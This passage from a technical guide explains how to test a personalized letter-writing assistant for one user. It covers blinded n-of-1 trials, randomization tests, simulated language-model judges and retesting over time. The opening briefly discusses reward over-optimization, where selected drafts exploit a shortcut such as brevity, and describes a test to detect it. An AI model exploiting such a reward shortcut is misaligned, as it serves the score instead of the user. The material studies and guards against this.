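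The developer should then lay the letters picked from 64 drafts side by side and read them. If 15 of the 20 are under 30 words, or all open with the same phrase, the developer has probably found the shortcut. For a fine-tuned assistant, the developer can run an equivalent test by saving copies at several stages of training and having Ana rate letters from each.

If the test exposes a fault, her new choices can go into the fitting data, since they cover the kind of letter the model got wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. For fine-tuning, Gao and colleagues' formulas suggest that, under simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that retraining does not reduce the part of the overestimate caused by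 random error. The retrained model then needs a new set of test requests.

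## Running a randomized, blinded trial with one person

In the fresh-response test, Ana compared two letters side by side. At work she gets one draft at a time, edits it and sends it, so an assistant that wins side-by-side comparisons may not make her work easier. She can test this by using the personal assistant on some days and a general one on others, with the order chosen at random and hidden from her. Doctors have long used this design, called an n-of-1 trial, to learn whether a drug helps a particular patient.

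### How the design works in medicine

Gordon Guyatt's group at McMaster University published their first randomized, blinded trial with one patient in 1986. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) describes the patient, a man with poorly controlled asthma who took several drugs, including theophylline. He alternated between periods on theophylline and periods on an identical-looking placebo, and kept a diary of his symptoms. He stopped after two pairs of periods because the difference was already obvious to him. When the doctors looked up which periods were which, they saw that his symptoms had been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it, and his asthma improved even on a lower dose of steroids.

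The design has five main parts:

- Periods come in pairs, one with the drug and one with the placebo. Comparing periods that are close together reduces the influence of slow changes in the illness.
- A random draw decides the order within each pair, so nobody can save the drug for the weeks that look promising.
- Neither the patient nor the doctor knows which period is which. In 1800, John Haygarth published a comparison of metal "tractors", a supposed treatment for rheumatism, with wooden imitations, and showed that the benefit came from the patients' imagination.
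- A washout, which is a stretch without treatment, lets the effects of one period fade before the next begins. Researchers can also ignore the first part of each period.
- The researchers fix the outcome before they start.

Reports of these trials often omit such details. *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 100 reports, of which 79% did not name a main outcome and 91% did not say whether anyone had checked for carry-over, meaning effects that last into the next period. The companion paper, *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015 Statement* (Vohra, Shamseer and colleagues, 2015), contains a checklist adapted from CONSORT, the general standard for reporting randomized trials. The checklist includes the planned sequence of periods, how the researchers generated it, who was blinded and how the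 analysis dealt with carry-over. CONSORT has since changed, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* recommends using the existing extensions until they are aligned with the new version.

The design never became common. Within two years, the McMaster group completed 57 trials for patients referred by other doctors. The group reached a definite answer in 88% of the trials, and 39% of the doctors changed their treatment plan. But interest faded and the service closed. When researchers randomly assigned patients to an n-of-1 trial or ordinary care, the n-of-1 trials generally brought no dramatic benefit. Mirza and colleagues also blame the workload, since pharmacists had to prepare matching placebos and doctors had to write questionnaires and go through the results. Ana's trial avoids most of that work because a program can switch assistants overnight.

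### Two series of trials with statins

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because they believe the tablets make their muscles hurt. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, ran a separate n-of-1 trial for each of 200 people who had stopped for this reason or were thinking about it. Each trial lasted a year and had six two-month periods, three with a statin and three with a placebo, in random order. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 10 daily during the last week of each period, to avoid carry-over from the previous one.

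The 151 people who rated their symptoms in both statin and placebo periods averaged 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on the placebo. After adjustment, the difference was −0.11 points (95% interval, −0.36 to 0.14), so the statin did not make symptoms worse on average, even among people who had blamed it.

Participants also received their own results. Of the 113 who finished and discussed them, 17 had symptoms that averaged at least one point worse on the statin, and the researchers told them that it might be contributing to their symptoms. These individual results are much weaker evidence than the group result. Each person had one of only eight possible sequences, so even a perfect match between symptoms and statin periods would occur by chance one time in eight. Some of the 17 probably felt worse on the statin only by chance. In addition, 86 of the 200 participants did not complete the trial.

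Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, added months without tablets to a comparison of statin and placebo, which helps explain why people blamed the statin. They gave 60 people who had stopped taking statins twelve one-month bottles each: four with statins, four with placebos and four empty. On a scale from 0 to 100, symptoms averaged 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The symptoms were real, but about 90% of the increase on the statin also occurred on the placebo.

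This trial also shows how an outcome chosen in advance can fail. The researchers had planned to divide each patient's increase on the placebo by the increase on the statin. For some patients the increase on the statin was close to zero, which made the ratio enormous, and the average was 2.2 with an interval from −62 to 67. A statistician advised them to pool the patients before dividing. Ana should therefore use the difference between her ratings and avoid measures such as "percentage improvement".

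### Designs for effects that linger

Three types of single-case design could suit an assistant:

| Design | Procedure | Problem if effects linger |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The person goes without the treatment, then with it, then without and with it again | The person may not return to the starting point |
| Alternating treatments | The person switches quickly between conditions, often from day to day | One day can affect the next |
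| Multiple baseline | The treatment starts at different times for different behaviours, settings or people, and then stays | An early start for one behaviour may change the others |

Richard Wiseman, surgeon to Charles II, reported an accidental withdrawal design in 1676. Laced stockings reduced the swelling in a patient's legs. Someone persuaded the patient to take them off, and the swelling came back. When Wiseman restored the stockings, the patient recovered. The repeated improvement is stronger evidence than a single one, but the patient knew when he was wearing stockings, and nobody had chosen the dates at random.

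Ana can alternate assistants daily to learn which one writes better drafts. Yesterday's letter won't affect today's draft if the assistant stores nothing overnight. Alternating won't work if she wants to know whether months with a personal assistant change how she writes, because she can't unlearn a habit by the next morning.

A multiple baseline avoids this problem because it never takes the assistant away. Suppose Ana writes reminders, quotes and replies to complaints. For each kind of letter, a program randomly picks the day she starts using the personal assistant, from days 6 to 10 for reminders, 11 to 15 for quotes and 16 to 20 for complaints. If the assistant helps, each kind of letter should improve when its starting day arrives. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible schedules, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/125, or 0.008. However, if Ana learns to give the assistant better instructions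 while writing reminders, her quotes may improve before their starting day, and the effect will look smaller than it is.

Most published standards for these designs cover reporting. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* is the counterpart of CENT for single-case designs, and it expressly makes no recommendations on study design or analysis. The SPENT guideline covers protocols for n-of-1 trials. The RoBiNT scale comes closer to measuring quality, with 15 items for rating a trial's risk of bias. Ana can meet every reporting standard and still run a poor trial, but writing down the SPENT items first would at least force her to make the important decisions before she sees any results.

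### Ana's trial

Ana wants to know which assistant gives her better drafts, so she alternates days:

1. The developer sets up two assistants that differ only in the reward model that picks the best of 16 drafts. Both use the same language model, the same examples of her letters and the same page.
2. Ana uses both for a week without recording anything.
3. The trial then takes four weeks, with one pair of days on Monday and Tuesday and another on Wednesday and Thursday. If she misses a day, she discards the pair and makes it up on a later Friday and Monday, with a new random order.
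4. Before each pair, a helper collects six letters that can wait, and divides them into two batches of similar difficulty, one for each day. Only then does a program toss a virtual coin to decide which day gets the personal assistant.
5. At the end of each day, Ana rates the three drafts as a set, from 1 (would never send) to 7 (would send as they are), in half points. The program counts her edits. The rating is the main outcome, because it follows the standard she chose at the start.
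6. Nobody looks at the assignments until she has finished all eight pairs. If she could stop whenever the personal assistant was ahead, luck would give her too many chances to declare it the winner.

She also decides beforehand to test only whether the personal assistant is better, since she will keep the general one if the two are equal. Her results are as follows:

| Pair | First day | Rating, personal | Rating, general | Difference | Edits, personal | Edits, general |
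|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | General | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | General | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | Personal | 4.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | General | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | Personal | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | General | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | General | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 9 |

The personal assistant averages 5.4 and the general one 4.5, and the differences add up to 7.0.

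### The randomization test

Suppose the choice of assistant made no difference, so that Ana would have given each day the same rating with either one. Then the coin toss determined only which of the two ratings in a pair counted as "personal". If it had landed the other way for pair 1, the difference would have been −1.0 instead of 1.0. Eight coin tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely results, and each gives a pattern of plus and minus signs for the same eight differences.

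The test counts the patterns whose total is at least as high as the observed 7.0. If all eight differences were positive, they would add up to 8.0. Making any one of the three half-point differences (pairs 2, 4 and 7) negative lowers the total to 7.0, and any other change brings it below 7.0. So 4 of the 256 patterns reach at least 7.0, and p = 4/256 = 0.016. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large results in favour of the general assistant, gives 0.031.

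The same method works for the edits. Ana made 23 fewer edits with the personal assistant, and 8 of the 256 patterns give a reduction at least that large, so the one-sided p-value is 0.031. This adds only modest support, because a day with poor drafts tends to have both a low rating and many edits.

To see how large the true gain might be, Ana can subtract a hypothetical gain from all eight differences and repeat the test. A two-sided test at the 5% level does not reject gains from 0.25 to 1.5 points, so that range is her 95% confidence interval. The interval assumes the gain is the same every day. The trial shows the personal assistant got better ratings, but the benefit could be too small to notice or large enough to change how she works.

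The test doesn't require the ratings to follow a bell curve or the days to be independent, because its probabilities come from the coin flips. The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher, who described an experiment on whether his colleague Muriel Bristol could taste if the milk had gone into a cup before the tea. But the analysis has to assume the same randomization method that the trial used. As *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains, researchers can also randomize all the periods together instead of within pairs. Ana would then have 12,870 possible sequences instead of 256, but the one drawn might put most of the personal days in a quiet fortnight.

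The number of coin tosses also limits what a trial can prove. Four pairs can't give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.063, so Ana needs at least five to reach the 5% threshold. Shamseer and colleagues quote the summary of a trial in which one woman took feverfew, a herbal remedy, to prevent migraines. She had 3.0 attacks a week on placebo and 1.5 on feverfew, and the summary reports "clear efficacy". But she took each substance for two weeks, then repeated both in reverse order. Even if a coin toss decided which came first, only two sequences were possible, so the toss alone can't give a p-value below 0.5. Her daily records contain more information, but using it requires assumptions about how one day's headache affects the next.

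It would be a mistake for Ana to analyse her ratings of the 48 letters as 48 independent results, because letters from the same day share her mood and the program tossed the coin only eight times. A review cited by De Carvalho and colleagues found that 84% of published medical n-of-1 trials ignored this kind of dependence between measurements.

Eight pairs can reliably detect only a fairly large effect. If Ana's differences vary as much as they did here, a trial of this size would detect a true gain of 0.9 points about nine times in ten, but would miss a gain half as large more than half the time.

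### When the style gives the assistant away

A placebo tablet can look exactly like a statin, but the two assistants' letters must sometimes differ, or there would be nothing to test. Ana may notice that the short letters come from the personal assistant and rate them higher because she expects them to suit her. The randomization test can't distinguish this from a real benefit, since both would raise her ratings whenever the coin picked the personal assistant.

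The statin trial with empty bottles shows that expectations can have strong effects, and that people can't identify those effects from their own experience. Neither the intensity of patients' symptoms after starting a tablet nor their relief after stopping it distinguished the statin from the placebo. If Ana had known which assistant she was using, her impression that the drafts improved at once would have been equally poor evidence.

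Using the same language model and examples for both assistants removes most of the obvious clues. After each pair, Ana can also guess on which day she used the personal assistant and say why. Random guessing would get at least seven of the eight right only 3.5% of the time. If she does that well, her reasons matter more than the score. She may say that the letters were better, which may only mean that the assistant worked. But if she says that it always ends with "Kind regards", she recognized it by something irrelevant, and the developer should remove the clue and run new pairs.

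A more demanding remedy adds a third assistant that uses a reward model fitted to a stranger. The program would randomize three days at a time, and Ana would know only that some days use a model fitted to somebody else. If she often mistakes the stranger's days for her own and rates them just as high, her expectations probably explain much of the gain. This design takes 24 days instead of 16 and still can't fully separate her liking for a style from the pleasure of recognizing it as hers.

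### Habits, tasks and novelty

Carry-over could distort Ana's result in either direction. After a day of good drafts, ordinary ones may look worse than they are, which exaggerates the gain. Or she may learn from the personal assistant to give clearer instructions, which improves the general assistant's drafts the next day and hides part of the gain. The developer can clear the assistant's stored memory every night and choose letters from unrelated client matters, but Ana will still remember the earlier drafts. She could use each assistant for three days at a time and rate only the third, as the statin researchers used ratings from only the last week of each period, but eight pairs would then take almost ten weeks of work.

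Comparing the two orders gives a rough check for carry-over. The difference averaged 0.5 points in the three pairs that began with the personal assistant and 1.1 in the five that began with the general one. We would expect this if some of the benefit lasted into the following day, but also if Ana rated the second day of every pair more generously. With so few pairs, chance could easily produce the gap. Carry-over can't create a difference between two assistants that have exactly the same effect on her, so it makes the size of the gain less certain but doesn't invalidate the test.

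Differences between tasks are easier to deal with. If Tuesday's letters are harder than Monday's, the coin toss gives each assistant the same chance of getting them. Matching the batches reduces the remaining noise but can't remove it, and pair 4 may have gone against the personal assistant only because the helper misjudged a letter. The trial also leaves out urgent letters, so its result may not apply to them.

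A new assistant can seem impressive for a few days just because it's new. The unrecorded first week lets some of that wear off, and using both assistants that week ensures that neither is the only new one. If novelty explained the gain, the differences should shrink over the month. Ana's differences averaged 0.6 in the first four pairs and 1.1 in the last four, so they show no sign of shrinking. This check would miss a novelty effect that lasts longer than a month, or a lasting change in what she prefers, which only a later retest can reveal.

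### Why one good response proves little

If Ana had skipped the trial and used each assistant for one day, she could have got any of the eight differences in her table. She would have been delighted with the result from pair 5 but would have cancelled the personal assistant after pair 4.

Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, argues that medical researchers often mistakenly divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders" after observing each one once. He describes a trial in which 71 patients tried two doses of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and 8 only to the lower one. If responding were a fixed trait, the last group should not exist, because a drug that works for someone at a low dose should also work at a higher one. The most likely explanation is that the same person responds on some occasions and not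 on others. Of the 28 patients who responded to the lower dose, 8 (29%) would have looked like non-responders if the researchers had tested only the higher one.

Group results for drugs are as ambiguous as pooled preferences. If paracetamol relieves 60% of headaches in a trial, it might work for everyone 60% of the time, in which case there are no special responders to look for. Senn proposes comparing the treatments at least twice in each person to see whether the same people benefit again.

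Suppose a developer's users each try both assistants for one day, and 14 out of 20 prefer the personal one. The other six may not benefit from it, or they may have had a bad day. A series of n-of-1 trials can separate these explanations, because repeated pairs show how much each person's result varies by chance. The developer can then subtract the chance variance, as with benchmark scores.

Suppose 20 people complete eight pairs each, and their average gains have a mean of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.6. If everyone's differences vary as much as Ana's, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.26, so the true gains have a standard deviation of about 0.54. If the true gains follow a bell curve, the personal assistant is really better for about 71% of people and worse for the rest. The developer then has a reason to look for what distinguishes the two groups, which would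 be pointless if chance explained nearly all of the spread.

The series also improves the estimate for each member. If Ana belonged to this group, shrinkage would lower her estimated gain from 0.88 points to about 0.77.

*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* warns that the right analysis depends on the question. To test whether the choice of assistant made any difference to these 20 people, the developer can treat their 160 pairs as 160 results. To predict the gain for a new user, the developer needs a model that lets the gain differ between people. The accuracy of that prediction depends mainly on the number of people, so more pairs from each of the 20 would add little.

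### What Ana can conclude, and what the next user can't

Ana has good reason to keep the personal assistant. For letters that can wait, in the month she tested, choosing drafts with her own reward model caused higher ratings than choosing them with the general one. This is an average effect over her days, so not every draft will necessarily be better. The conclusion also depends on how well the blinding worked, and 24 letters from each assistant are too few to rule out a rare but serious fault.

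Ana's result is weak evidence about the next user, because a trial with one person doesn't show how much people differ. Her gain of 0.88 could be typical, or she could be one of the few people who benefit. Zuidersma and colleagues recommend repeating the study with more people from the same population, then in other populations and settings, and generalizing only if the effect appears in a large majority of a representative sample.

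In a series of single-person drug trials, everyone gets the same tablet, but each user of a personal assistant gets a different reward model, fitted to that user's choices. A series of trials of personal assistants can therefore test the method of making the models. Even if the method works for most people, it may still produce a bad model for the next user.

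## Using a language model in the person's place as judge

Every test so far is limited by Ana's time. In the test of how much selection is too much, she rated only about 65 of the assistant's 1,280 drafts. Judging 1,000 pairs of letters at four minutes each would take her about 67 hours, but a simulated judge could finish them overnight. To create one, the developer gives a language model information about Ana, such as an interview or her list of complaints, then shows it two letters and asks which one she would send.

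The verdicts are also cheap. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults based on two-hour interviews. In the paper's latest version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a simulation's answer cost about 0.3 cents and a participant's about 12 cents. At that price, 1,000 simulated verdicts on Ana's letters would cost about $3, but they would be useful only if they matched her own.

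### When one profile builds both the model and the judge

Suppose the developer writes in a profile that Ana likes short letters, and uses the profile both to build her personal reward model and to prompt the simulated judge. The reward model scores short letters higher, and the judge approves of them. They agree because both follow the profile, and they would agree just as often if it were wrong and Ana had chosen short letters only because she was reading on her phone. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of what Ana prefers.

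It helps to build the judge from different information, such as an interview with Ana, and to keep her comparisons for the reward model. But two language models can also share habits they didn't get from her, such as a preference for polite, tidy text, and only Ana's own choices can expose an error that both make.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, point out that most research on personalization replaces people with invented personas, simulated users or model judges. To see what this hides, they took 550 real conversations by 50 chatbot users and collected almost 19,000 human judgments on three steps of personalization:

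- **Extracting facts about the user.** People found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when they came from real conversations instead of synthetic ones. In the doubtful cases, the most common fault was overgeneralizing, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". Another was mistaking the task for the person, as when a fictional cover letter gave a user five years of marketing experience.
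- **Choosing which facts matter for a new request.** Language models agreed closely with each other but marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than people did. The Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts the excess at two to three times, so the first figure is probably in percentage points.
- **Writing the response.** People judged the personalized response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated the personalized responses as better. Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with them.

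People did find the personalized response better in the other 45.4% of cases, so the result doesn't show that personalization is useless, only that a model judge can find it successful when human readers don't. However, the conversations came from existing datasets, so the people judging were strangers to the users. They also often disagreed with each other about the extracted facts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well a model judge would match the user in question.

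Ana can at least correct her own profile. In a small test with 250 facts, Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to flag unsupported ones and a language model to revise them. The share of facts that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### How closely simulations match real people

Park and colleagues had the actual people available. After the interview, participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and answered it again two weeks later. The simulations had to predict their first answers to 150 questions:

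| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

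Predictions based only on a person's age, sex, race and politics were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Predictions based on the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and people's own consistency. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but a perfect simulation could exceed 100% on that ratio, as a perfect reward model could for Ana.

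The interview doesn't have to be long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Half an hour might therefore be enough for Ana, if the questions are about letters and not her life story.

The same information didn't help with choices that involved money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the prompted simulations predicted these choices better than the sample average. Within each game, the correlation between the simulated and real choices averaged 0.11, while people's own choices on the two occasions correlated at 0.44. People's accounts of themselves seem to be a better guide to their opinions than to what they do when they have something at stake. Choosing a letter to send to a client involves both an opinion and a stake, so Ana can't tell from either result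 what accuracy to expect.

The simulations were also far more consistent than the people. Park and colleagues ran the interview-based simulations twice for 200 participants. The simulations gave the same answer to 96% of survey questions, while the participants repeated 80% of their answers. In the economic games, the figures were 89% and 53%.

High consistency isn't a fault in itself, since a good predictor should give the likeliest answer every time. But it has three consequences for Ana:

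- Asking the judge ten times and taking the majority adds very little, because the ten verdicts will be nearly identical. They would repeat a mistake just as reliably.
- The judge's repeat agreement can't replace hers. A figure of 96% would put her consistency ceiling at up to 98%, when her own repeats put it between 80% and 88.7%.
- Simulated experiments can exaggerate effects. Across five experiments, the best-informed simulations overstated the size of the effect by a median factor of 4.9, partly because simulated people varied less than real ones. If Ana used a simulated judge to plan the size of her next test, she would probably plan one that was much too small.

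### A lot of information, but a generic answer

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences, then had them repeat some of the tasks. Anyone can use the data to build "digital twins", simulations of particular people. The twins were 71.7% accurate on held-out tasks, compared with 81.7% for the people themselves when they repeated the tasks.

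These figures look similar to those from the General Social Survey, but the scoring is more generous because it gives partial credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%. A score of 72% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a twin with no information about the person would have scored.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to hiring by algorithm, and asked their twins the same questions:

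| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving a language model five hundred of a person's answers, to make it that person's "twin", raised its accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person. The gain over a model given only demographics was not significant. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less from person to person than the real answers did. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer of the model given no information than to the person's own answer.

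The correlation improved more because it measures whether the model predicts higher answers for the people who give them. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics may predict 3 for both, while one given more information may predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point each time, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

Park and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their best-informed simulations matched the real person 73% of the time and matched a simulation with no information 64% of the time. The newer language model may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. A more likely explanation is how closely the information about each person related to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes partly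 from other attitudes in the same survey, while Peng and colleagues used personality tests and economic choices to predict reactions to new material.

If that is right, a judge for Ana would do best with examples of her earlier choices between letters. But her reward model was trained on those same choices, so they are also the information most likely to make the test circular. To avoid this, Ana could make 20 extra comparisons that only the judge sees.

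Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations on questions where one answer was more socially desirable, and that twins seemed more likely to give that answer. A simulated Ana might similarly choose a polite reminder when the real Ana would send four curt lines.

### Checking the judge against Ana's choices

Before using a simulated judge, the developer should test it on Ana's 50 held-back comparisons:

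1. The developer fixes the judge's information, instructions and underlying language model, and makes sure that none of them draws on the test items.
2. The judge sees each pair twice, with the letters in both orders. Toubia and colleagues cite evidence that the order and labels of the options can influence a language model's answers. If the verdict changes with the order, the developer counts it as half right.
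3. The same language model judges the pairs again without any information about Ana, and then with a stranger's profile.
4. The developer compares the judge's mistakes with the reward model's.

Suppose the judge matches Ana on 35 of the 50 pairs, and the version with no profile matches her on 31. The profile may have helped, but chance could easily produce a difference of four pairs.

The last step tests for circularity directly. Ana's reward model got 14 of the 50 items wrong, and the judge got 15 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about four items. If about 11% of Ana's choices differ from her settled preference, a good model and a good judge will both miss those, which raises the expected number of shared mistakes to about six. If they shared 12, they would agree with each other on 45 items, although each matched Ana on only about 35. The judge would then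 approve 12 of the reward model's 14 mistakes, and the developer should rebuild the judge from other information.

### Using the judge to screen candidates

A judge that is right 70% of the time can still save Ana work if she makes the final decision. Suppose the developer has 12 versions of the assistant that differ in their prompts and number of drafts. The judge compares each version with the current assistant on 100 requests, and Ana tests only the two it rates highest in a blinded comparison. If the judge is wrong, she may miss a better version, but she won't adopt a worse one just because the judge preferred it.

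Screening has its own bias. Simulated people tend towards the typical answer, so the judge may discard the version that suits Ana's more unusual tastes. She can guard against this by also testing one version drawn at random from the ten the judge rejected. The judge's score for the winner will also be too high, for the same reason that the best of 16 drafts has an inflated score, so the developer should use that score only to choose what Ana tests.

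### Correcting the judge's average

Sometimes the developer wants a number, such as how often Ana would choose the personal model's letter over the general model's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, combines a few human labels with many predictions. The predictions supply a provisional average, and the human labels show how far off it is. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the formula in a version that can be written for Ana as

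estimate = λ × (judge's average on new requests) + average of (Ana's label − λ × judge's label) on requests that both have judged

A label is 1 if the personal model's letter wins and 0 if the general model's does. The weight λ sets how much the judge's labels affect the estimate. When λ is 0, the estimate is the average of Ana's own labels.

Suppose Ana judges 40 ordinary requests, and the judge labels the same 40:

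| | Judge picks personal | Judge picks general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks personal | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| Ana picks general | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

The judge agrees with her on 28 of the 40 requests, or 70%. It picks the personal model's letter 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for her, so it overstates the win rate by 10 points. The developer then has it judge 400 more requests from last year's correspondence, and it picks the personal model's letter in 320 of them (80%).

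With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 80% − 10% = 70%. This removes the judge's average error, but the 10-point correction is itself a rough estimate from 40 requests. The best weight depends on the correlation ρ between Ana's labels and the judge's:

λ = ρ × (standard deviation of Ana's labels / standard deviation of the judge's) / (1 + n/N)

Ana labelled n = 40 requests, and there are N = 400 new ones. The correlation in the table is 0.27, so λ is also about 0.27, and the estimate is 0.27 × 80% + (67.5% − 0.27 × 77.5%), or 68.2%.

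| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error | Equivalent number of Ana's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's 40 labels alone | 67.5% | 7.4 points | 40 |
| Judge alone | 80% | 2.0 points, ignoring its bias | – |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 70% | 8.7 points | 29 |
| Correction with λ = 0.27 | 68.2% | 7.2 points | 43 |

The language model judge's estimate looks the most precise, but it has a bias that more requests won't reduce. Giving it full weight produces a worse estimate than ignoring it. With the best weight, 400 simulated verdicts improve the estimate about as much as three more from Ana would, which saves her 12 minutes.

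A better judge would save Ana more time. If it had agreed with her on 34 of the 40 requests, 25 times on the personal letter and nine times on the general one, the correlation would be 0.65. Her 40 labels would then be as informative as about 65, saving her an hour and 40 minutes.

### When the correction saves no labels

The correction reduces the variance of the estimate by at most

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

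so only the correlation matters once there are plenty of predictions. A judge can have exactly the right average and still save nothing. Wang and colleagues give an example from the Twin-2K-500 data, a classic experiment in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. The effect of the wording was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins, so the twins seemed to reproduce it. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003. The twins gave practically no information about who would answer higher or lower than the others.

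Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce the variance by 6.7% at best. Wang and colleagues also asked whether the twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. That would have required a correlation of about 0.32, which none of the 12 sets of twins reached. In a second test, six language models predicted attitudes towards the opposing political party, for which they had directly relevant information. The best model's average correlation was still only 0.22.

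Those correlations are across people, but Ana needs one across requests. Her judge might do better, since it has to predict one person's taste across many letters instead of the differences among thousands of people. By the same formula, for 40 labels plus the judge to give as precise an estimate as 50 labels alone, ρ² must be greater than 1 − 40/50, so the correlation must be above 0.45. To match 80 labels, it must be above 0.71.

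Ana's inconsistency also limits how much a judge can help. If she picks the two models' letters about equally often, ρ² can't exceed 0.60, the correlation between her choices on two occasions. Even a perfect judge with unlimited requests could therefore make her 40 labels only as informative as 40 / (1 − 0.60) = 100 labels.

If a circular judge shares the reward model's profile so closely that it picks the personal letter every time, it averages 100% on both the labelled and the new requests. The two averages cancel out whatever the weight, so the estimate is 67.5%, the same as from Ana's labels alone. The correction keeps the judge's bias from inflating the estimate, but the judge adds no information.

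The correction also assumes that the 40 labelled requests and the 400 new ones are of the same kind. If the new ones came from another business, the judge's error on Ana's letters might not apply to them.

Finally, 40 labels are too few to measure the correlation well. An observed value of 0.27 has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.53, so Ana can't tell whether the judge is useless or fairly helpful. The developer could use more of her labels to find out, or to choose among several versions of the judge, but Wang and colleagues count such labels toward the total labeling effort. If selecting a judge takes 50 of her labels and the judge saves her only three, she would do less work by judging the letters herself.

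## Retesting as the person's preferences change

Six months after her trial, Ana finds that she is editing more of the personal assistant's drafts. The developer hasn't touched the reward model, so either something around it has changed or it was never as good as its score. There are four possible explanations, each with its own remedy:

| Explanation | What would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
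| Ana's preferences changed | She reverses her verdicts on old test items more often than her inconsistency explains | Fit the model to new judgments |
| Her tasks changed | The model does well on new letters of the old kinds but badly on new kinds | Add comparisons of the new kinds |
| The assistant changed | For the same requests, the model ranks the old assistant's letters well and the new one's badly | Refit on the new assistant's letters |
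| The first score was lucky | The model does badly on unused pairs from the original period, although Ana still makes her old choices | Collect more data or return to the general model |

Suppliers update and withdraw language models, so the developer may be unable to run the old assistant again. The developer can prepare for this by having the assistant write 60 extra pairs at the start and storing them unjudged. If Ana later judges 30 of these and the model scores badly, the cause can't be new tasks or a new assistant. The developer can then use her old test items to check whether she has changed.

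A small drop in the model's score could be due to chance. If the model scored 72% on its first 50 items and 64% on 50 new ones, the 8-point difference would be smaller than its standard error of about 9 points.

### Telling change from inconsistency

Ana's repeat agreement after two weeks was 32 out of 40. After six months, she judges the same 40 items again without seeing her earlier choices, and matches her first verdict on 24. Her agreement has dropped from 80% to 60%, and the standard error of that drop is

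√(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.6 × 0.4/40) = 0.10

The drop is two standard errors, which is borderline (p = 0.046). This calculation treats the two figures as if they came from different items. Ana can learn more by comparing all three verdicts on each item:

| Pattern | Items |
|---|---|
| Same verdict all three times | 20 |
| Only the first verdict differs | 4 |
| Only the two-week verdict differs | 4 |
| Only the six-month verdict differs | 12 |

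If Ana were merely inconsistent, the verdict that differs from the others would be equally likely to fall in any round, so we would expect about 7 of the 20 mixed items in the last row. The probability of 12 or more landing there by chance is 1.3%.

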